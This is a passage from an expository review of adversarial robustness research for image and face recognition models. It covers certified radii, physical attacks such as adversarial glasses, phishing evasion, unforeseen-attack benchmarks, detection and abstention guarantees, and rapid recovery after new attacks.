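where d is the number of values in the picture. For a certificate in ℓ2 and an attacker in ℓ∞, p is 2 and 1/q is 0, so the first term is 1/√d. The square root of 37,632 is about 194, and 0.64 / 194 is about 0.0033. One step on the usual scale of 0 to 255 is 1/255, or about 0.0039. The certificate therefore doesn't cover a change of a single step to every value, which no one would see.

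An ℓ2 certificate guarantees little against ℓ∞ changes because the ℓ2 set is a ball and the ℓ∞ set is a cube. In d dimensions, the corners of a cube are √d times as far from its centre as the middles of its faces are, so in 37,632 dimensions only a tiny cube fits inside the ball. An ℓ∞ certificate also guarantees little against ℓ2 changes. A certificate for an ℓ∞ change of 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.031, because an attacker can put her whole change into one value.

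The theorem shows where the guarantee stops, but there may be no attack just beyond that point. A developer who worries about ℓ∞ changes can also certify against them directly, for example with the interval method. The theorem is therefore a weak criticism of certificates in general. It is more useful as a warning to buyers, who can't judge a certified radius without knowing its norm and the image size.

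The glasses are a bigger problem. A frame covering 6.5% of the picture covers about 2,446 of the 37,632 values. If it changes each of them by 0.3, its ℓ2 distance from the original is

√(2,446 × 0.3²) ≈ 15

or about 23 times the certified radius. The 0.3 is an assumption, not a measurement, but the result doesn't depend much on it. At 0.1 per value the distance would be 4.9, still nearly eight times the radius. To stay within 0.64, the frame could change each value by only 0.013, or about 3 steps out of 255, far less than the error that printing and scanning alone introduced in the 2016 experiment.

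A developer can't just add more noise until the radius is large enough. If the right answer wins 90% of the vote, a radius of 15 requires noise with a standard deviation of nearly 12. Even if all 10,000 noisy copies agree, the standard deviation must be more than 4.6. Pixel values run only from 0 to 1, so noise this strong would make the picture unrecognizable. Higher resolution doesn't help either. If doubling the picture's height and width lets the developer double the noise, the radius doubles, but so does the distance between the pictures with and without the glasses.

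The glasses therefore fall outside the certificate, but a smoothed model might still resist them. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) tested this in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*. They trained a face recognition network on ten people, with 300 to 500 pictures of each, and drew adversarial glasses of the 2016 shape onto the image files. The attacker knew the network and only wanted to dodge recognition. With randomized smoothing at three noise levels, accuracy fell below 20% under relatively weak versions of the attack, and often almost to zero under strong ones. Adversarial training on small pixel changes did somewhat better. Its best version kept just under 40% accuracy against strong attacks, but recognized fewer than 70% of ordinary pictures, about 20 points worse than the original network.

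Wu and colleagues considered whether the models failed because they had never properly learned to resist small changes or because the glasses were a different problem. The second explanation is more likely, because the same models held up much better against the small changes their developers had trained them to resist.

Wu and colleagues' second experiment slightly supports Mangal and colleagues' view that resistance to small changes is a minimum requirement worth meeting. When they put adversarial stickers on 40 pictures of stop signs, the best smoothed model kept slightly more than 60% accuracy under strong attacks, well above the accuracy of adversarially trained models. Resistance to small changes therefore sometimes carries over to physical attacks, but a developer can't tell when it will without testing. A buyer worried about glasses has to test with glasses, whatever the certificate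 covers. The minimum requirement is still worth meeting where doing so reduces accuracy only slightly, but in the face recognition experiment it gave almost no protection against the best-known physical attack.

### Certificates for wrong answers

A certified radius is the distance to the nearest picture that gets a different answer from the model. Researchers often describe it as the distance to the nearest adversarial example, but Cullen and colleagues point out that this is true only if the model's original answer was right. If an attacker has already altered the picture and the model has named the wrong person, the nearest picture that gets a different answer may be one the model identifies correctly. Their other theorem states the consequence that a certificate of any size may belong to a right answer or a wrong one, so having a certificate doesn't show whether someone has tampered with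 the picture.

They illustrate this with a model that ignores its input and always gives the same answer, with 75% of the vote. If a single runner-up has the other 25%, the smoothing formula at σ = 0.5 gives every picture a certified radius of about 0.34, even though the model is as useless as a gate that opens for everybody.

Cullen and colleagues admit that the point may seem obvious, and supporters of certification accept it. In their argument about the passport gate, Mangal and colleagues assume only that the attacker changed the picture by no more than ε, and the theorem does not refute that argument. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can know that the attacker stayed within ε.

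Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, attacked certified models with changes that were large in pixel distance but smooth and without obvious shifts in colour, so the pictures still looked natural. They chose the changes so that the altered picture landed deep inside a region where the model gives the same wrong answer throughout. The certificates for these wrong answers were true, since no picture within the stated radius of the altered one would have changed the answer, but the original picture was outside that radius.

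On a collection of small photographs, with σ at 0.5, attacked pictures had an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for ordinary ones. An operator who took a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy picture would have trusted the attacked ones more. Ghiasi and colleagues describe larger radii for attacked pictures as the general pattern, but their ImageNet results show the opposite at the two higher noise levels. At σ = 0.5, attacked pictures averaged 0.38 and ordinary ones 0.61. A small radius could therefore be a useful warning sign in some systems, though no theorem supports relying on it. The experiments used pictures of objects and changed the image files directly. In face recognition, this corresponds to an injection attack, not to something a person could wear.

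The certificates that Ghiasi and colleagues obtained were valid, unlike the false ones that faulty software produces. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, 2025) reports that one published program certified any output whose scores were all equal, at any radius, even though the slightest change could alter the answer. A programmer can correct that mistake, but no correction to the software would remove the certificates that Ghiasi and colleagues obtained.

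Certificates may also help attackers directly. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2023), an earlier paper with the same lead author, used certified radii to guide an attack. No change smaller than the certified radius can alter the model's answer, so the attacker can skip all of those. Once she has a wrong answer, she can use its certificate to work out how far she can move back towards the original without losing it. The median change was more than 10% smaller than with other attacks, although on ImageNet the method succeeded less often than a standard attack. The attack didn't break any certificates. The paper recommends keeping both the radius and the vote shares secret, since anyone who knows the shares and the noise level can work out the radius.

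Travellers at a gate don't need to see a radius, so an operator can easily follow this advice, and a developer can still publish average figures for buyers. Secrecy won't stop an attacker who has the model, because she can compute the certificates herself. It is also unclear how much the smaller changes help her. Gilmer and colleagues argue that pixel distance is a poor proxy for how easily people detect an attack, yet both of these papers treat it as a reliable one and cite them in support. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel, for example, is hard to see but changes it by a large distance in any norm. If attackers rarely need their changes to be faint, an attack that makes those changes 10% fainter is a minor threat.

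The 2025 paper's remaining complaint is that words such as "guarantee" and "certified" may lead a buyer to think the problem is solved and drop other precautions, which the paper calls "security theater". One reply is that a misread guarantee is a failure of communication and doesn't affect the mathematics. Cullen and colleagues discuss a version of this reply, that certificates are still tools for technical users, and answer that non-technical people will make decisions based on them anyway. They call for research into how users understand such claims, so it's hard to say how often the misunderstanding occurs. A seller could prevent most of it by stating the norm, the radius, the size of the picture and one familiar attack that the guarantee doesn't cover.

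### What attackers have done

Gilmer and colleagues reasoned mostly from scenarios. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues looked for evidence from working systems. They first searched a public database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

They then obtained records from a security company whose software detects *phishing* pages, which imitate a trusted company to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify 9,174 pages that imitated the 40 most popular targets. Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of them until they had 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks on these pages were simple, and some pages combined several. In 25 cases the attacker had changed the style of the company's name, in 23 the logo was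 blurry, in 20 the attacker had cropped the logo, and in 16 the company's name was missing. Nothing about the pages suggested that anyone had calculated a gradient, and phishers have used methods like these for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they can't rule out sophisticated attacks, because a finished page doesn't show how it was made. Their choice of pages also biases the result. They looked only at pages that the software had classified with low confidence, so they would have missed an attack that made it misclassify a page with high confidence. They also picked out candidates by eye, so they could not have caught changes too faint to see. The study is good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weak evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare.

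Their second case is a public contest in 2021, in which teams had 42 days to disguise ten phishing pages from seven detectors without altering how the pages looked. Four teams got all ten pages past all seven detectors. The winners, two specialists from the security company Kaspersky, used only 320 queries, and a single person finished third with 608 queries, in 12 days. The winners had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, which takes many queries, but they dropped the idea when they saw how few the leading team had used. They relied instead on their knowledge of how web pages work, and their method had little in common with the attacks in the research literature.

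The third case is Facebook's system for blocking spam. It checks whether posting is automated, whether the account is genuine and whether the account behaves like a normal user's. It examines the content last, using the kind of neural network that researchers usually attack. A blocked spammer can't tell which check caught her. A certificate for the network would cover only one of these four layers, and an attacker has to get past all of them. Face recognition systems also have other layers, such as document checks and limits on the number of attempts, and a mathematical certificate doesn't cover those either.

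None of these cases involves faces, but the known frauds against remote identity checks, with their masks, wigs and borrowed photographs, look similar.

A supporter of certification can answer that gradient attacks may still appear, even though they are absent today. Apruzzese and colleagues quote the head of AI at Sophos, another security company, who says that the expense lies in building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common trace, rather than in calculating an adversarial example. If so, the cost could fall sharply for everyone else once one group has built and sold such a tool. The evidence from 2022 therefore suggests that an operator with a limited budget should deal with masks, replayed videos and stolen photographs before faint pixel changes, but it doesn't show that faint changes will never matter.

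### How far the attack set can grow

Supporters of certification can accept most of this and propose to prove guarantees for more realistic attack sets. Increasing ε is not enough, as Gilmer and colleagues showed with pictures of handwritten digits. They tested the strongest defence then available against small ℓ∞ changes by altering only the background of the pictures, and the defended model got every altered picture wrong. A ball large enough to contain these pictures would also contain pictures of other digits, so no correct model could give one answer throughout it. In a cruder attack, they drew a straight line across the picture at a random angle, and the median number of tries before the model made a mistake was six.

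The set therefore needs a different shape as well as a larger size. For physical attacks, Wu and colleagues suggest a set in which the attacker places a rectangle of fixed size anywhere in the picture and fills it with any colours. They used such rectangles in adversarial training, and the resulting models resisted glasses and stickers far better than the conventional defences had, even though glasses aren't rectangular. Their evidence is experimental, but the vote-counting method for patches can prove robustness against a similar set. The facial attributes that Pérez and colleagues used also make the set more realistic.

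The action spaces that matter most for face recognition are harder to write down. There is no formula for deciding whether a disguise would make a guard suspicious, or whether an altered picture still shows the same person. Gilmer and colleagues agree with Mangal and colleagues that an attacker could fool a neural network that judged such things. But Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to pick a particular system, find out how people attack it and defend against those attacks, instead of keeping to pixel distances.

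The replies do not fully answer this objection. Each wider set of attacks is a real improvement, but developers can widen the set only after somebody has described a new kind of attack precisely enough, and nobody has described an unforeseen one. A prosthetic disguise, which Gilmer and colleagues would expect at a guarded checkpoint, changes the shape of a face in ways that neither the width of a patch nor five facial attributes can express.

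## The case for preparing models for attacks they have not seen

Nobody can list every disguise in advance, but adversarial training sometimes helps against kinds of attack that the training data didn't include. For example, the face recognition models that Wu and colleagues trained on coloured rectangles also held up fairly well against glasses. A model trained on enough kinds of change might learn to rely on the features people use to recognise faces, such as the shape of a nose, which would leave a new kind of attack with less to exploit.

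Nobody can test a model against attacks that don't exist yet, so researchers withhold whole kinds of attack from training and then measure the model's accuracy against them. The people who design the test already know these attacks, so even a good result is only indirect evidence about attacks that nobody has thought of.

### Withholding kinds of attack

*Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduced the term "unforeseen attack" and a test called ImageNet-UA. In its commercial example of the problem, advertisers change pixels in their adverts to get past ad blockers trained on the previous generation of adverts.

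Researchers trained networks on pictures from 100 ImageNet categories, altered within an ℓ2 or ℓ∞ limit, and then attacked them in six other ways. One attack limits the total size of the pixel changes (the ℓ1 norm). Elastic warps the picture, JPEG alters the values that a compressed image file stores, and Gabor covers parts of the picture with a striped noise pattern. Fog and Snow imitate weather. In each case, the attacker uses gradients to choose the details, such as the brightness of the snowflakes. Light snow chosen this way exposed more weaknesses than heavy random snow.

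Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so Kang and colleagues compare each model with a specialist. For one attack, the score is

100 × (the model's accuracy, summed over six strengths) / (the best accuracy of models trained on that attack, summed over the same strengths)

A score of 100 means the model does as well as one trained on the attack. The overall score is the average over the six withheld attacks.

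| Training | Accuracy without an attack | Score against ℓ∞ changes | Average score against withheld attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞ changes up to 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2 changes up to 2,400 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Some robustness clearly carries over, since the score against the withheld attacks more than tripled after training on ℓ2 changes. But increasing the size of the ℓ∞ changes used in training from 4 to 16 raised the score against ℓ∞ changes and lowered it against everything else. A buyer who saw only the ℓ∞ results, which are the ones research papers usually report, would have chosen the worse model. Training on both norms took twice as much computation as ℓ2 training and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

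Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues later revised the 2019 paper and expanded the test to 19 attacks. The main score uses eight of these, and developers may use the other eleven to tune their defences. The new attacks include Wood, which overlays rings like those in timber, and Kaleidoscope, which overlays coloured polygons. The revised score is plain accuracy, averaged over the eight attacks at medium strength, so it can't be compared with the scores above. The models in the next table classify pictures into all 1,000 ImageNet categories.

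| Model and training | Accuracy without an attack | Average over eight attacks | Easiest attack for the model | Hardest attack for the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 1.6% | 6.3% (Wood) | 0.0% (JPEG, Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ∞ | 54.5% | 10.0% | 23.9% (Wood) | 0.7% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ResNet-50, ℓ2 | 56.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% (JPEG) | 0.3% (Kaleidoscope) |
| ViT-base, ℓ∞ | 76.8% | 25.8% | 52.6% (JPEG) | 8.1% (Kaleidoscope) |
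| DINOv2, no adversarial training | 86.1% | 27.7% | 46.2% (Kaleidoscope) | 14.2% (Snow) |

DINOv2, a large model trained on a huge number of unlabeled pictures, had the highest average of the models tested, although nobody had trained it to resist attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues see this as a sign that general progress in computer vision also brings some resistance to unforeseen attacks.

That reading may overstate DINOv2's robustness. Against small ℓ∞ changes, DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy under the standard search for adversarial examples but 0.0% under a stronger search. The stronger search only reduced the accuracy of the ResNet-50 trained on ℓ∞ changes from 38.9% to 33.8%. All eight attacks in the main score use the standard search, so DINOv2's score of 27.7% may partly reflect a search that works badly on that model. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest using the stronger search in future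 work.

Even if the models' scores are right, they are low. In a separate study on 200 categories, people chose the correct label for 91.2% of attacked pictures and 95.4% of untouched ones. They chose from a list of possible labels, so the comparison with the models is rough, but the attacks evidently left most pictures recognizable.

Some methods that need less computation also helped. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, Kaufmann and colleagues combined ℓ∞ training with PixMix, which mixes other images into the training pictures. This raised average accuracy under attack from 37.3% to 45.1%, and accuracy without an attack from 89.3% to 91.4%. A method that trains a second network to generate useful noise reached an average of 51.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues describe this as an improvement from 21.4%, but ordinary ℓ∞ training reached 39.8% in the same comparison,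 so the gain is about 11 points instead of 30.

### Training on changes that people can't see

Another approach is to train on a much broader set of changes, ideally every change that people don't notice. Nobody has an exact description of that set, so Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi approximate it in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) with a distance called LPIPS. To compute it, a program feeds two pictures to an image classifier and measures how much the classifier's internal values differ. A small warp can change many pixels but leave these values nearly the same, so it counts as a small change in LPIPS, though not in ℓ2. *Perceptual adversarial training* is adversarial training with a limit on this distance instead of on ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

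An attacker could fool the network that computes the distance. Mangal and colleagues objected to using such a network in a proof for this reason, but the problem matters less in training, because a training method can be useful even if its measure of similarity is sometimes wrong.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) make a more serious objection in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. Laidlaw and colleagues tested their models on ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, recolouring and small warps as unseen attacks, but the LPIPS training set already contains a large part of each. Much of the success therefore comes from choosing a broad training set, which is useful but doesn't show that the model can handle an attack outside it.

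Models also had limited resistance to attacks inside the set. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with an LPIPS limit of 1 was accurate on 27.8% of pictures when the attacker could use the most effective of those four attacks on each one. Its accuracy was 9.8% against the strongest LPIPS attack, even though that attack was limited to half the distance used in training.

In Kaufmann and colleagues' test on 100 ImageNet categories, perceptual training scored an average of 26.2% against the withheld attacks. They report the best score for ℓ2 or ℓ∞ training as 22.6% in one place and 25.0% in another, so the advantage of perceptual training is either 3.6 or 1.2 percentage points.

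### When robustness carries over

Dai and colleagues (2022) also study when resistance to one set of attacks implies resistance to a larger set. Let S be the set of changes used in training, and let T be the set available to the real attacker, a larger set that contains S. The *loss* measures how badly the model does on a picture. L_S is the average loss when the attacker picks the worst change in S for each picture, and L_T is the same for T. A developer can estimate L_S, but needs to know how much larger L_T might be.

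Suppose the first part of the model, h, turns a picture into a list of features, and the second part turns the features into scores. Dai and colleagues define the *variation* of h over T as the distance between the features of the two altered versions in T that differ most, averaged over pictures:

V(h, T) = average of max ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖, for x₁ and x₂ in T(x)

The worst picture in S and the worst picture in T both belong to T, so on average their features differ by no more than V(h, T). If the second part of the model stretches distances by at most σ, and the loss changes at most ρ times as fast as the scores, then

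L_T − L_S ≤ ρ · σ · V(h, T)

This uses the same idea as a Lipschitz certificate, but it limits the average loss over pictures instead of giving a guarantee for each picture. If ρσ is 1 and the variation is 0.5, the average loss can rise by at most 0.5. One common loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. If this loss rises from 0.2 to 0.7, the probability falls from 82% to 50%.

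The developer still can't calculate V(h, T) without knowing T. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that variation over the known set limits variation over the unknown one. They call the link an *expansion function*, s, and require that

V(h, T) ≤ s(V(h, S))

for every h the model could learn, with s(v) shrinking to zero as v does. If such a function exists, the developer can reduce the risk from T by reducing variation over S, without knowing anything else about T.

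For example, suppose h multiplies a single number by 3. If the training attack moves the number by up to 0.1 in either direction, the features can differ by up to 0.6. If the real attacker can move it by up to 0.2, they can differ by up to 1.2. The second figure is twice the first for any multiplier, so s(v) = 2v works. Dai and colleagues prove that such a link exists for ℓp attacks whenever the features are a suitable linear function of the pixels.

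Suppose a developer trains a face recognition model only on recoloured glasses, and an attacker then wears a false chin. The model could ignore the area around the eyes completely, making its variation over S zero, and still depend heavily on the chin. No expansion function can exist in that case, because s(0) would have to be both zero and greater than zero. The theory therefore gives reason for hope about new attacks that resemble the old ones closely enough for the same features to matter, but no way to know whether the next attack will be one of them.

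Dai and colleagues turned the result into a training method, *variation regularization*. It adds a penalty to ordinary adversarial training, so that for each picture the model minimizes

worst loss over S + λ · (largest distance between the features of two pictures in S)

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. The next table shows the effect on a small network and CIFAR-10. The last column counts a picture only if the model survives every attack tried on it: the one used in training, larger ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, small warps and recolouring.

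| Trained on | Penalty | Accuracy without an attack | Under the training attack | Under warps or the training attack | Under all the attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | No | 82.83% | 47.47% | 4.38% | 2.48% |
| ℓ∞ | Yes | 72.91% | 48.84% | 18.62% | 12.59% |
| ℓ2 | No | 88.49% | 66.65% | 0.76% | 0.33% |
| ℓ2 | Yes | 85.21% | 67.38% | 34.40% | 11.77% |

The model trained on ℓ2 changes became much more resistant to warps and lost only about three points of ordinary accuracy, while the one trained on ℓ∞ changes lost nearly ten. Both still fail on almost nine pictures in ten if the attacker can choose among all the attacks. The penalty also helped perceptual training. In Kaufmann and colleagues' test, it raised average accuracy under attack from 26.2% to 29.5% but lowered accuracy without an attack from 75.0% to 69.4%.

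Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bound can be very loose and that nobody knows whether expansion functions exist for neural networks in general. They looked for one by measuring 315 saved versions of a network for each training attack. In every case, a straight line with a fairly small slope bounded the variation over the larger set. This is encouraging, but they measured only ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, which are closely related.

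They also mention that some people use adversarial examples to avoid surveillance by face recognition, and that a defence that works against unforeseen attacks would work against those examples too. This drawback is rarely discussed in the literature.

### Good averages and bad worst cases

The average scores so far give every attack equal weight. This suits an operator whose attackers choose their methods without knowing what works. An attacker who can practise on a copy of the system will choose the attack it resists least, and an average can hide that weakness almost completely. For example, a model that scored 75 against each of eight kinds of attack and 3 against a ninth would average 67.

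Real models show much the same pattern. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 published defences on CIFAR-10 against 180 attacks (nine kinds, each at 20 strengths). None of the defences had been trained on all of the attacks. As in the first version of ImageNet-UA, a score of 100 means that the defence does as well as a model trained on that attack. The highest average score was 67.76. When each defence was scored by its worst result instead, the highest score was 3.30.

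The score of 3.30 is the defence's accuracy as a percentage of a specialist model's accuracy under the same attack. If the specialist gets 50% of the pictures right, the defence gets 1.65% right. Even if the specialist got every picture right, the defence would get only 3.30%, while random guessing among ten categories would get 10%. Because the score is relative to a specialist, it can't be explained simply by the attack being impossible to resist. But a single model may not be able to match all 180 specialists at once, so the best achievable worst-case score may be well below 100.

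The defence that scored 3.30 was perceptual training with variation regularization. Of the 16 defences, the three with the best worst-case results ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average, and they were the least accurate on ordinary pictures. Because the two rankings put different defences first, a seller could quote whichever placed its product higher.

Warps were the hardest kind of attack to resist. Against elastic warps, even the best defence averaged only 38.48 over the 20 strengths. In a separate experiment, Dai and colleagues tracked perceptual training and found that the average score rose while the worst-case score fell because of elastic warps. Adding a million generated pictures to the training data also improved the average but left the worst case about the same. Larger networks did no better than smaller ones, and often did worse. These are the standard ways of improving machine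 learning, but here they did little for the worst case.

### Testing face recognition

These results come from pictures of animals, vehicles and household objects. A developer of face recognition could use the same design, for example by training a detector of presentation attacks on printed photographs and screens and then testing it on masks. The theory of expansion functions gives a reason for caution about the outcome. The detector may learn to recognize screens by their visible grid of pixels, which would not help it detect a silicone mask.

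*A Test Suite for Efficient Robustness Evaluation of Face Recognition Systems* (Zhang and Sun, 2025) presents RobFace, a quicker way to test the recognition model itself. RobFace is a fixed collection of altered face pictures, grouped by type of change. The groups include small ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, adversarial patches and glasses, face masks, and changes in pose, lighting and age. One group has 2,334 pairs of pictures in which glasses cover no more than 5% of the image. The tester runs the system on every pair and counts how often it still correctly judges whether the two pictures show the same person.

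Normally, a tester has to search for a new adversarial example for every picture and every system, which can take hundreds of steps and usually requires access to the model's internals. The RobFace test suite avoids this search because a picture designed to fool one model often fools others. Zhang and Sun generated many candidate pictures, selected a combination whose results agreed closely with those of the slower search methods on a set of face recognition systems, and checked the agreement on other systems. They report that the suite gives consistent results more than 200 times faster. To stop developers from training on the published pictures, they provide a way to generate a different suite from a secret random number.

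RobFace can therefore predict how a previously untested system would perform against the kinds of change in its suite, but not against other kinds. That prediction is useful to a buyer who can't see inside a product and has to retest it after every update. Zhang and Sun note that a weakness to one kind of change doesn't necessarily imply a weakness to another, and the same must hold for strengths. A developer could use the suite for a withholding test, for instance by training on patches and saving the glasses for the final test. The result would still concern altered image files, not people in front of a camera.

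### Letting the model refuse

The methods described so far make the model answer every time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, let it abstain, and prove a guarantee that holds however an attacker changes the inputs. The learner needs labelled examples from some ordinary source, P, and must see all the test inputs, without labels, before it answers any of them. Some or all of the test inputs may come from an attacker who knows everything about the system and has unlimited computing power. The model is guaranteed to give few wrong answers on the test inputs and to seldom refuse ordinary inputs from P.

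For example, suppose a system receives a single number, and the right answer is "match" whenever the number is below some unknown cut-off and "no match" otherwise. In 1,000 labelled examples, the largest number labelled "match" is 0.79 and the smallest labelled "no match" is 0.81. The system outputs "match" up to 0.79 and "no match" from 0.81, and abstains in between, so no number an attacker submits can produce a wrong answer.

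The system seldom refuses to answer ordinary users. A new number from P falls in the gap only if it would have been the largest "match" or the smallest "no match" among all 1,001 numbers. The chance of that is at most 2 in 1,001, or about 0.2%. If the system had to answer every time, the attacker could submit only numbers from the gap, and a wrong guess about the cut-off could make every answer wrong. The guarantee therefore depends on abstention, and it does not limit how many of the attacker's inputs the system refuses.

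The cut-off example doesn't need the test inputs in advance, but slightly more complicated rules do. Suppose the right answer is "yes" inside some unknown interval and "no" everywhere else, and all the training examples happen to be "no". The interval could then lie in any gap between the examples, so a system that abstained wherever it might be would refuse nearly everything. Goldwasser and colleagues note that no guarantee of this kind existed before theirs, even for intervals.

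A learner with access to the test inputs can look for a gap in the training data that contains many test inputs, and refuse the inputs there. Ordinary inputs would rarely cluster where the training data had none. The system may still give wrong answers for a few stray inputs in other gaps, so it makes few errors but doesn't eliminate them.

The guarantee covers any class of rules with a limited *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible combination. It is 1 for cut-offs and 2 for intervals. In general, a class with a higher VC dimension needs more training examples to reach the same error rate.

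### Would the guarantee suit a border gate?

A border gate meets one of the theory's requirements because it has an officer who can deal with refusals. The operator also wouldn't have to anticipate the attack, which no other guarantee discussed so far allows.

But a gate has to process each traveller within seconds, and the basic guarantee requires collecting all the test inputs first. A passport office that checks a day's renewal photographs together would suit it better. Goldwasser and colleagues also give guarantees for inputs outside the original batch, but data from last month's travellers can't reveal a kind of attack that first appears today.

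Another difficulty is that the limit on errors applies to the test inputs as a whole. If a gate handles 10,000 travellers and the guaranteed error rate is 0.1%, the system may make ten errors. If only ten of the travellers are impostors, it could admit all of them and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee is therefore strongest against an attacker who submits many altered pictures, and weak against the rare, careful impostor who worries border agencies.

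The guarantee about refusals holds only for people whose pictures resemble the training data. If the airport replaces its cameras or opens a route from a country that the data hardly covered, honest travellers' pictures may differ from the training data as much as attackers' pictures do, and the gate could send a whole flight to the officer. An attacker whose prosthetic disguise fools people more easily than software might also want to be sent to the officer.

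The mathematics also works better for simple rules than for modern networks. The VC dimension of a neural network generally grows with its number of parameters, so a face recognition model with millions of them could need an impractical number of labelled examples before the guaranteed error rate was low enough to be useful. If a mask is good enough that the camera records the same picture as it would of the real traveller, no rule based on the picture alone can classify both correctly. The operator would need other evidence, such as a fingerprint.

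### Detection is hard too

Many researchers have tried a more practical form of abstention, in which a detector flags suspicious pictures and the model answers only the rest. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that detecting an altered picture and recognizing the face in it are closer in difficulty than they seem, even though the detector doesn't have to work out what the picture originally showed.

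Suppose a system with a detector accepts ordinary pictures and names the right person. For any altered picture within a distance ε of an ordinary one, it either raises an alarm or still names the right person. The following procedure turns it into a classifier that never needs to abstain, as long as the attacker stays within ε/2:

1. Take the attacker's picture and search through every picture within ε/2 of it.
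2. Stop at any picture that the detector accepts.
3. Give the system's answer for that picture.

The search always succeeds, because the original picture is within ε/2 of the attacker's and the detector accepts it. Any other picture the search might find is also within ε/2 of the attacker's, and so within ε of the original. Because the detector accepted it, the system's answer for it must be right.

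Searching every nearby picture would take impossibly long, so nobody could use this classifier at a gate. Detection might therefore still be easier in practice, because the proof doesn't rule out a fast robust detector where no fast robust classifier exists. Tramèr used the result to check the published claims for 14 detectors. For 12 of them, the claims would imply a classifier that, though very slow, was far more robust than any researchers had built. The researchers who proposed the detectors presumably didn't think they had made such a breakthrough. More likely, their tests were too weak, as Carlini and Wagner had already shown for many earlier detectors.

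If a seller claims that its detector catches every alteration up to a certain size, a buyer can apply the same check by asking whether any known classifier resists alterations half that size. The result doesn't count against more modest claims, such as that a detector at an airport catches most of the masks people currently use.

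## The case for noticing new attacks and recovering quickly

A detector that catches most of today's masks will need an update when attackers switch to something else. Researchers usually score a defence as if nobody could change it after release, so one successful new attack counts as a defeat. Dai, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples*, argue that this is the wrong test for a system its operator can update. They cite the worst-case score of 3.30 from MultiRobustBench and conclude that a single model is unlikely to withstand every future attack. They therefore argue that a defence should include a way to update the model quickly when a new kind of attack appears, a property they call *adversarial resilience*.

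### Three error limits and a deadline

Their definition uses four quantities:

- δ_c is the error rate the operator will tolerate on ordinary inputs.
- δ_k is the error rate it will tolerate on known attacks.
- δ_u is the error rate it will tolerate on a new attack, which may be higher than δ_k.
- Δt is the time allowed for recovery.

Suppose a new attack appears at time t′. Let K be the set of attacks in use before then, and K′ the same set with the new attack added. M_t is the model in use at time t, and L(M, K) is its error under the attacks in K. The definition requires

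L(M_t′, K) ≤ δ_k

L(M_t′, K′) ≤ δ_u

L(M_t′+Δt, K′) ≤ δ_k

and an error on ordinary inputs of at most δ_c throughout. The second line means that the model must already have some resistance to the new attack when it appears, so a fast update procedure is not enough. The third line covers old attacks as well as the new one. An update that stops face swaps but lets masks through again would fail.

To calculate L, the operator can average over attacks, assume that the attacker uses the most effective attack on each picture, or assume that she can combine several attacks on one picture. Dai, Xiang and colleagues consider the last two more realistic for security, because an attacker will keep using any weakness she finds.

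A hypothetical identity-check service tolerates error rates of up to 2% on honest customers, 5% on known attacks and 30% on a new attack, and it allows seven days for recovery. For simplicity, the limits apply to each kind of attack separately.

| Day | Event | Masks and replayed videos that succeed | Face swaps that succeed | Honest customers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The service opens | 4% | None tried | 1% |
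| 100 | Fraudsters start using a face-swapping program | 4% | 24% | 1% |
| 130 | An investigator notices | 4% | 24% | 1% |
| 134 | The service installs an updated model | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The updated model meets every error limit, but the service fails the definition because recovery took 34 days. If fraudsters made 50 attempts a day with the program, they opened 12 false accounts a day, or 408 in total. They opened 360 of those in the 30 days before anyone noticed and 48 during the four days of engineering work.

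Meeting the definition would not have prevented all the harm either. With a 30% limit and a seven-day deadline, the same fraudsters could still have opened 105 accounts.

### When the defender learns how the attack works

The 2024 paper also sets out a simpler problem, *continual adaptive robustness*, in which the defender learns the form of each new attack. For example, she might learn what kinds of small warp an attacker can apply to a picture. She can then apply those warps to her own training pictures to create as many examples as she needs, and she already knows whose faces those pictures show.

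This is realistic when researchers publish an attack or the company's own security team discovers it. If a criminal discovers it first, the simpler problem still limits the error to δ_u, but it sets no deadline for noticing the attack, and the recovery period starts only when the defender learns of it. The invented service passes by that standard because it installed the new model four days after its investigator noticed the face swaps.

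A developer can solve the simpler problem by training a new model from scratch on all known attacks whenever the list grows, but this is slow. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, studied a faster method. The developer trains a model against the attacks known at the start, then *fine-tunes* it (trains it briefly again) each time she learns of a new one.

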